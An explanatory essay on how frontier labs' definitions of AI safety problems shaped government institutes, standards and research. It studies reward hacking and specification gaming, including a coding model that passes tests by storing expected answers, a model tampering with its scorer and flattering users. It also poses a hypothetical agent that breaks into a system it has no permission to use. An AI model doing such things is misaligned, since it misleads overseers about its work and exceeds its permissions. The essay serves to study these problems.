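# How Frontier AI Labs' Definitions of Safety Problems Shaped Research, Government Institutes and Standards

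## The labs, the public bodies and the idea of a problem framing

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also publish much of the most cited research on how such models could do harm and how to prevent it. When governments began setting up AI testing institutes in 2023, and legislators and standards committees began drafting rules, many of the terms they chose for the problems they meant to address were already in use at the labs.

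Three terms have spread especially widely. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it without doing what they meant the measure to capture. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A *dangerous capability* is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

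The companies may have partly set the agenda for their own overseers, but some of the terms are older than the labs' interest in them, and some of the influence runs from public bodies to everyone else. Tracing these influences requires some knowledge of how a model is made, who the organisations are and what powers they hold.

### The labs and their models

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. None of the three has any public authority, but each owns its models, decides who may examine them before release, and holds the records of how people use them.

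A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, software has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including harmful text.

Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on sample conversations and have people or another model pick the better answer in each pair. They use these choices to build a scoring program, the *reward model*, which estimates how much a judge would like an answer. They then adjust the language model to favour answers that score well. If a computer can check the result, such as by running a test on code, that check can supply the score.

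The same process teaches the model to refuse. Developers include requests for, say, help with a weapon, and score a polite refusal above a useful answer. The model then strongly tends to decline similar requests. It still has the underlying knowledge, and an unusual wording may get it to answer, so companies often add separate filters that scan its inputs and outputs.

A structured test of a model is called an *evaluation*. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do at its best. Testers give it virology questions, for example, or a practice computer network to break into. Others measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a programming task when cheating is easier than solving it. Still others measure safeguards, such as refusals and filters, which testers try to get past. A model that has expert knowledge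 of pathogens but almost always declines to share it can look alarming on a capability test and reassuring on a safeguard test, so an official's impression of the model depends a good deal on which result they ask for.

### Institutes, standards bodies and outside testers

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 by converting a task force into what was then called the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside government with, by its own count, over 100 technical staff, and it moved to the Cabinet Office under the reorganisation described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Ministers' language is consistent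 with this. In November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the labs to work with the institute on new standards and offered them its evaluations as a form of support, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It has since been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable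 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders trying to trace its definitions can therefore read what it intends to test, but much less about how it has recently applied its terms.

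*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the most useful early survey of these bodies. It counts seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar, and identifies a "first wave" of three: the UK, the US and Japan, which set up its institute in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The survey sorts their work into research, standards and international cooperation, and finds that evaluations are central to each. It explains that evaluations let officials decide in advance what they will do if a model passes or fails a test, and that the results give governments a common language.

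Two details in the survey help explain how a definition spreads. First, companies and a handful of nonprofits started safety evaluation around the turn of 2023, before any of the institutes existed, so the institutes inherited their method. Second, by autumn 2024 only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act autonomously, and whether users could jailbreak them. The Japanese institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to adopt other institutes' evaluations. A definition that one or two well-staffed organisations settle can therefore reach a dozen governments without each government debating it separately.

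The survey covered the organisations when they were young, and for the US it had to rely mostly on published plans, but the basic pattern has held since. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. The institutes' international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name that appears in NIST's list of AI news.

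The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024, does much of what an institute does, but it also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Of the institute-like bodies that Araujo and colleagues examined, it was the only one whose work fed explicitly into regulation.

Standards bodies are older, slower and less well known. NIST, founded in 1901, develops measurement methods and guidelines but has no general power to impose them. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, yet Japan aligned its own guidelines for business with it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1947) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1906) publish standards that companies follow by choice, or because a customer or a law requires it. The European committees CEN and CENELEC have more legal influence because they write "harmonised standards" in support of EU legislation. A company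 that follows one is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement, so a definition in a technical annex can acquire legal force without a parliament having debated it line by line. Until those standards are ready, codes of practice serve a similar purpose, and a company that does not adhere to the code has to prove compliance by more burdensome means.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. METR, in California, grew out of a project that began in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Apollo Research started in London in 2023. They have no legal powers and usually work with whatever access a lab agrees to give.

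### One harm, framed three ways

Suppose a man with depression has talked to a general-purpose chatbot every night for two months. One night he asks whether he should stop taking his antidepressants without telling his doctor. The chatbot replies that he knows his own body best. He stops taking them and gets much worse.

An engineer at the lab will probably see a refusal failure, meaning that training did not teach the model to withhold encouragement from a request like this one. The natural way to measure it is to send the model a fixed set of perhaps a thousand risky messages and count the bad replies. The remedy is more training examples and perhaps a filter. If the count falls from 80 to 10, the engineer has good reason to think the problem is mostly solved. All of this can happen inside the company without anyone speaking to the man.

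Someone who studies how people use software might instead start from the two months. On this view, the cause lies in the product. Its memory makes the chatbot feel like a friend, its manner is tuned to what users rate highly, and it offers no route from the conversation to a human being. Scoring single replies won't reveal much of that, so the researcher would need to follow users for weeks, compare them with people on a differently designed version, and record their mood and whether they saw a doctor. The remedy might be a hand-off to a clinician, limits on long sessions, or a business target other than time spent. Users could get worse even if the engineer's score were perfect. For example, a model that shuts down every mention of depression would pass the thousand-message test, but a lonely person might then stop raising the subject with anyone.

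A health lawyer could look at the same case and ask why the company was allowed to offer this service. A psychiatrist needs a licence and a drug needs approval, but the chatbot in this example needed neither. The lawyer would count reported injuries, products that reached the public without an independent check, and the months that passed before an authority acted. The remedy would be a statute that requires approval before sale, mandates incident reporting or imposes liability for the harm, and it might leave the model itself unchanged.

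Each of these is a *problem framing*, a way of stating a problem that specifies its cause, how to measure it and what would count as a solution. The framings are compatible, and a sensible government might act on all three. But they require different people and data, and some are much harder to act on than others. A lab can run the refusal test overnight on its own model, while the product study needs usage records that the company holds, and the legal remedy needs a majority in a legislature. The refusal framing therefore has an advantage, independent of any lobbying, because it produces a number quickly.

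Araujo and colleagues summarise a similar criticism of the safety institutes by researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The researchers argued that developers can game tests such as benchmarks, and that testing a model in isolation cannot establish what it does in the settings where people use it. They also thought that such tests covered bias and fairness too little. Defenders of the institutes, who define safety differently, can answer that a specialised body has to leave things out and that other agencies already handle health, employment and discrimination. That answer works only if those agencies have the staff and access to do so.

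### What "the labs defined the agenda" can mean

The claim that the labs defined the agenda runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that the labs' definitions shaped the field can mean that the labs coined the terms. This version is the easiest to check, since papers have dates. It probably matters least, because a term can begin in a university or on an internet forum and have no effect on policy for years.

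It can also mean that the labs made the terms measurable. Whoever turns a concern into a test decides which examples count and what result passes, and later work tends to reuse the test. According to NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, which Araujo and colleagues quote, testing standards define the performance metrics, and these "in turn allow defining what constitutes an effective risk mitigation". Public bodies and researchers outside the labs also build tests and testing tools. UK AISI built Inspect, an open-source testing framework that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use, including some in the US. For its tests in 2024, the institute also drew on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests whose creators worked mostly at universities and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

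It can also mean that public bodies adopted the labs' version of a problem over other versions. This claim has the most political weight and is the hardest to establish. Finding the same phrase in a lab's policy and a government's guidance shows a resemblance, but showing influence requires evidence that officials passed over an available rival version. Even then, their reasons could vary. Officials might defer to the companies whose cooperation they need, which is the worry about regulatory capture that Araujo and colleagues describe. They might also take the lab's version because it was the only one with a working test, or because they think it is correct.

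TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has published guidance for testing generative AI that covers ethnic discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Some of these risks, such as discrimination and leaked trade secrets, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, while others are particular to China. The guidance also asks companies to watch for models that deceive people, replicate themselves or help produce biological weapons. These long-term concerns look much like those of the Western labs. The similarity could mean that the labs' framing reached Beijing, or that people who think about powerful AI tend to arrive at similar fears on their own, and the text of the guidance isn't enough to tell which.

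Four questions keep these claims apart for any given term:

1. Who coined it? The earliest dated use answers this, along with what the word meant at the time.
2. Who made it measurable? The thing to look for is the first test that other people could rerun, and who chose its examples and its passing score.
3. Who adopted it? An institute's test plan, a statute and a voluntary standard all count as adoption, though they bind companies to very different degrees. It also matters what alternatives the adopters had in front of them.
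4. What changed in adoption? A public body may widen a term, narrow it or attach a duty to it.

The last of these is easy to miss because the wording often stays the same while the function changes. Labs were evaluating their own models before any law required it, and they could act on the results as they saw fit. The AI Act lists state-of-the-art model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the obligations of companies that provide general-purpose models. A lab might run the same test on the same model in both cases, but under the Act it owes the result to a regulator.

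## Competing accounts of what counts as a safety problem

Anyone who claims that the labs narrowed AI safety needs a view of how broad it ought to be, and researchers disagree about that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the size of the harm or the researcher's method. This covers work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as work on bioterrorism and on machines that escape human control.

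Many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think they often don't follow it in practice. One habit is to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for example, defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Another is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that a project counts only if it uses engineers' methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models. The evidence for both habits is quotations from papers, websites and mission statements, which show that the habits exist but not how common they are.

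One argument for the broad definition is that it explains what the field has in common. Much of the work that everyone calls AI safety, such as making models robust to attack or studying how they work internally, uses present-day models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a definition limited to catastrophes would split research on a single cause.

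The rest of the case is practical. A community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent should do better than one that rules some projects out in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. They answer that these risks would get as much as they merit, though not automatically. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't explain how to judge what each risk merits. Researchers have no agreed way to compare a small chance of human extinction with ten thousand unfair job rejections. The Safety Conception settles what belongs to the field but not what should come first, which is mostly where the older accounts differ.

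### The existential-risk account

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, humans would come closer to being subordinate to them. The modern form of this fear comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

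The argument is roughly that AI systems will act on their own for longer stretches as they become more capable. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a system that plans well has reason to seek these things. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. The argument also holds that designers will struggle to specify everything they care about. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people without any hostility toward them, because it can use the resources they depend on.

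Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely superintelligence is to turn out well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises both positions. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so the work of aligning it with human interests has to come first. Yudkowsky thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Both see the problem as a mismatch between a machine's goals and ours that has to be solved before the machine is built.

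Extinction risk is hard to measure because nobody can observe the event in advance. Researchers instead forecast, reason from theory and look for small versions of the dangerous behaviour in existing models. Critics add that this work takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. They often attribute the focus on extinction to longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines as the idea that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns in decisions. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so even a person who cares only about the living has reason to worry if the probability is more than negligible. The underlying disagreement is about that probability and whether research done today can reduce it.

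### The ethics account

AI ethics researchers usually start from an already documented harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) retells the well-known case of a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The model estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients had spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

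*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three research communities and finds that each formed around a different danger: extinction for AI safety, accidents for research on robots and vehicles that work around people, and inequality for research on fairness in machine learning. Fairness research gained momentum from a ProPublica investigation of racial disparities in software that courts used in pretrial detention. The field has precise measures, such as whether a model makes errors equally often for different groups. Some of these measures are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, so somebody has to make a moral decision about which kind of unfairness matters most. Fairness researchers sometimes conclude that nobody should use a technology at all, as some argue about facial recognition in policing.

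Wang shows how far this account can diverge from the existential-risk account in policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter and called for independent audits. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either policy's safety standard and fail the other's.

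Engineers may not know what to change in a model to meet a demand for justice or inclusion, an objection to the ethics account that Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. An approach that starts from documented harm is also likely to be late when a new kind of system arrives. But ethics researchers have some reason to resist having their work subsumed under the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what a company owes a person its software has wronged, are not mainly about reducing harm and so fall largely outside that conception.

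### The system-safety account

Engineers who study disasters tend to distrust the search for a bad model or a bad component. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers, deadlines and incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Boeing defended a new subsystem on its 737 MAX by citing the subsystem's good record in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, good scores on tests of bias, alignment or resistance to attack describe only the model, which is one component of the system. Kroll and colleagues consider such properties necessary but not sufficient for safety.

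Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied this thinking to three of the five technical problems set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for real failures that fitted the descriptions.

"Safe exploration", for example, is about preventing harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber already had technology for supervising its drivers, but according to federal investigators, managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car's automation at any time but relied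 on it too heavily to react.

Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson to illustrate "scalable oversight", the problem of pursuing goals that are impractical to check often. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool meant to advise oncologists. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. Regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

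Raji and Dobbe illustrate the third problem, "negative side effects", with Netflix, which released viewing data for a public contest to improve its recommendations. Subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe use the case to question the assumption that designers mean well and don't expect the harm. Sometimes a company can foresee harm that will fall on other people.

This short workshop paper uses hand-picked cases that all predate today's chatbots, and it doesn't examine the other two problems on the list, reward hacking and changes in the data a system encounters. The Uber case is still hard to dismiss, because a researcher who tested only whether the oversight tool worked would have approved it.

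Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI because they distract from real systems. That seems hasty, because traditional safety engineering has no analogue for an autonomous agent, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. A valve may fail, but it doesn't try to get around the safety procedure. If AI agents do, engineers will need to add to their methods, although the lessons about managers and deadlines would still apply.

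### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases make the differences easier to see. In the first, a company screens job applicants with a model trained on the CVs of past employees, most of them white men from elite universities, and the model gives other applicants lower scores. In the second, a woman who talks to a chatbot every evening comes to depend on it and stops seeing her friends. In the third, an AI agent gets stuck on a task and breaks into a computer system it has no permission to use.

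All three are safety problems under the Safety Conception, because all three involve harm that research might reduce.

The hiring model is a typical problem for an ethics researcher, who would compare rejection rates between groups, ask whether rejected applicants can challenge the decision, and perhaps ask whether the company should be screening people this way at all. A system-safety engineer would ask who chose past employees as the standard and whether recruiters ever overrule the software, which may be working exactly as specified. Someone who worries mainly about extinction has little reason to study the model, except perhaps as a small example of a machine optimizing for a poor stand-in for what its designers wanted.

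Emotional dependence fits awkwardly into almost all of these accounts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives separate lists of the risks that ethics papers and safety papers address. Emotional over-reliance on AI is on the ethics list, while sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, is on the safety list, so the woman's dependence and the chatbot's behavior fall under different fields. In system-safety terms, there may be no faulty part, since every reply could be harmless on its own. On the existential-risk account, the case matters only if it shows something about how machines might manipulate people on a much larger scale.

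Researchers also can't measure this harm without studying people. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most thought research with human participants was valuable, but they lacked the time, money and access to participants to do it. Technical researchers tended to value it less than the others. Many respondents came from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the wider field may well value this research less.

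The break-in is the one case that every camp would take seriously. Someone who shares Bostrom's concerns would see it as a warning even if the agent did no damage, because the agent sought unauthorized access to reach its goal. An engineer would ask why the agent had a route to that system and who was watching the logs. An ethics researcher would probably ask who is accountable for the loss. A research agenda built around such cases would therefore draw few objections to what it includes. The hiring model is the better test of whether an agenda leaves something out.

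### The community that came before the labs

The existential-risk account is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and came from a community whose roots go back to the early 2000s. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024) that several overlapping groups had merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from longtermism and from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how they can do the most good.

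Ahmed told a philosophy podcast, in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the research began in 2022 and that the group started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker, to see who did AI safety work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, based on observing the places where the community meets and works. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists four such sites:

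- Career advising and web forums. Ahmed's example is 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It presented AI safety as neglected compared with AI ethics, and its job board sent readers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government.
- Forecasting, in which people estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and how likely disaster is.
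- Research papers. Members post much of their work on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- Prize competitions. A sponsor sets the question and judges pick the best answers, which is about as direct a way of framing a problem as there is.

The study concludes that the community's ideas keep reaching the wider debate about AI because its members hold positions in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points to the group's close networks and shared jargon, and to the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual community outside academia, these researchers avoided its drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

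If this is right, the labs may have inherited their framings more than they invented them. The dates fit, since Bostrom's book came out a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Young people who had absorbed the community's view of the problem then went to work at both. A government that adopted a lab's definition could have been indirectly adopting an idea from a philosophy book or a web forum.

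The evidence doesn't establish that much, however. Ahmed and colleagues show how a community recruits people and spreads ideas, but not why a lab chose one research project over another. Ahmed openly criticizes the community, though she also describes most of her interviewees as earnest and says that not all of them are effective altruists or longtermists. The labs also had commercial reasons to study some of the same problems, since it is hard to sell a chatbot that gives instructions for crimes such as arson. And once members of the community were running research teams at the labs, one person's idea could be both the community's and the lab's.

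### Safety and ethics in the published research

Several groups have tried to map the research itself, and the results depend heavily on where they drew the boundary.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 AI papers, mostly peer-reviewed, drawn from a November 2023 search of two databases for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". It sorts the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which have little to do with extinction. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would let people correct it. The review shows that a broad and rather ordinary engineering literature exists, but a search for "robust" was bound to find one, and the review left out the forums where the existential-risk community holds much of its discussion.

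In a 2026 study, the same two researchers compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from a list of labs, institutes and nonprofits. One researcher labelled all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts. The study found seven areas of overlap, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Jailbreaks now come up in both fields. Algorithmic management of workers and the lack of ways to contest decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, and self-improving AI almost entirely in safety papers. The language of the two fields has been converging, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers, although the researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. They took their six broad categories of ethics risk from a scheme by Laura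 Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and the eight types in the earlier review build on another DeepMind scheme.

Safety and ethics research are more separate in co-authorship than in subject matter. Roytburg and Miller traced who wrote with whom across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

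In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and compare the harms studied in safety and ethics research. Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and about 1% of safety papers studied human beings, which helps explain why emotional dependence is easy to miss. Part of this contrast follows from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They deliberately used the narrow definition in the labs' own frameworks and generally counted social bias in language models as ethics. They found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers over the six years, while Roytburg and Miller, who included robustness and explainability in safety, found nearly as many.

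Even under the narrow definition, work on the most alarming risks was scarce. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers covered biological weapons, dangerous-capability tests, scheming by models or methods for controlling models. Conference proceedings are a poor place to look for this work, because researchers often release it as preprints or blog posts, and labs publish many of their test results in the reports that accompany new models.

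## Reward hacking

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

AI theorists worried about a more extreme version. A machine that learns from rewards has to receive them through something physical, such as a sensor or a chip. A sufficiently capable machine could take control of that sensor or chip and give itself the highest possible score. Theorists call this *wireheading*, after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. By 2016 there was a small, mostly theoretical literature on it.

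### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Four of its six authors worked at companies: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.

The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful results that a system's designers neither wanted nor expected. It sets out five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

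- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it takes longer.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to tell the robot what to do with every stray object, so it has to learn from a few checks that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
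- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues thought that arguments about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals often led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They instead asked how errors arise in the ordinary process of building a system. They listed six sources of reward hacking. One is that a system can usually observe only part of what it is supposed to achieve, as with the robot and its cameras. Another is Goodhart's law. The amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

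"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then proposed ten remedies that a researcher could try to build, which turned a philosophical worry into something a graduate student could work on for a term. A designer could cap the reward, which removes the incentive for extremely high scores but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Or the designer could plant a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and shut the system down if it exploits the loophole. The paper also suggested an experiment based on the "delusion box", a theoretical set-up in which a learning system can distort its own perceptions to make its reward look high.

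"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" anticipated the objection that a bad reward is just its designer's mistake and that the remedy is more careful designers. It replied that the same few causes keep producing bad rewards across very different systems, so general methods might help. That reply has held up well, but the paper judges success by the designer's intention. In one of its examples, an advertising system displays popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, and the cost it mentions is a temporary loss of revenue. By this standard, a system that earned its owner exactly the intended profit by steering gamblers to casinos would not be hacking its reward. Raji and Dobbe had this sort of limit in mind when they complained that AI safety too often focuses on the developer's control over the reward and the training.

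Another lab, DeepMind, soon built a test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), written by eight of its researchers, presents a set of small simulated worlds, some of which let a learning system game its reward. The system receives only the reward, while a hidden performance function tracks what the designers wanted. The gap between the two shows how badly the system has gone wrong, and any researcher could test a different system in the same worlds.

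### Specification gaming, tampering and sycophancy

DeepMind researchers also popularised a rival name, specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The researchers had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down. In another, a simulated boat earned points for hitting green blocks along a racecourse, so it circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. In a third, a simulated hand learned to hover between a ball and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judges watching through the camera.

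Krakovna and colleagues saw some good in such behaviour, because for anyone trying to improve a learning algorithm, an unexpected route to a high score is a sign that the algorithm works. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the play by DeepMind's AlphaGo program that astonished expert Go players in 2016. They said they had no objective way to tell the kind of solution people approve of from the kind they don't.

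Writers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" loosely. In the strict sense, reward hacking occurs when, for example, training rewards a coding model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to write code that passes without working. Specification gaming also covers loopholes that a model exploits after training, whether or not any reward taught it to. In one case from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and sending the link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones counts as gaming.

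If the coding model instead alters the program that calculates its score, that is reward tampering, which is close to the old idea of wireheading.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. A model that praises a user's bad code may have learned to do so because people rated praise highly, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat this as a form of specification gaming. That makes sense if the company wanted the ratings to measure helpfulness. If the company mainly wanted customers to enjoy the product and come back, the flattery serves the ratings' purpose, even if it does the user no good. An outsider would need to know the company's intentions to decide whether the flattery is a problem as the 2016 paper defines it.

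### The mathematics

University researchers produced the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). They worked at Oxford, Cambridge and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The name was still unsettled, since the version they presented at a conference that year is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

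Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. Each policy has an average score on the proxy, the measure that training uses, and an average score on the true reward, which captures what the designers want. Write P(a) for policy a's proxy score and T(a) for its true score. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, a and b, such that

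P(b) > P(a) and T(b) < T(a).

Switching from policy a to policy b raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two measures are *unhackable*.

A programming task might have ten tests. One program computes its answers, passes nine of the tests and handles 90% of real inputs. A second program stores the ten expected answers, so it passes every test but handles only 10% of real inputs. Switching from the first program to the second raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1.0 and cuts the true score from 0.9 to 0.1, so the measures are hackable, and training that favours higher test scores will push the model towards the worse program. Ten fresh tests would probably restore the right order, since the first program should pass about nine and the second about one, but only until the model found a way to read those tests too.

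Skalse and colleagues asked how often a proxy is safe, using their own example of a cleaning robot. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room completely or not at all. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

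Even the safe version stops being safe if the robot can choose its actions partly at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both measures. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of days, which scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, on average. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

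A short version of the proof starts from the fact that two unhackable measures that are not constant must share a best policy and a worst one. A weighted coin can pick between these two policies. For any other policy, some weighting of the coin gives the same true score as that policy, and some weighting gives the same proxy score. If those weightings differ, a weighting halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which makes the measures hackable. The weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two measures rank all policies identically. This argument needs a system that can store the result of the coin flip, and a longer proof covers systems without memory.

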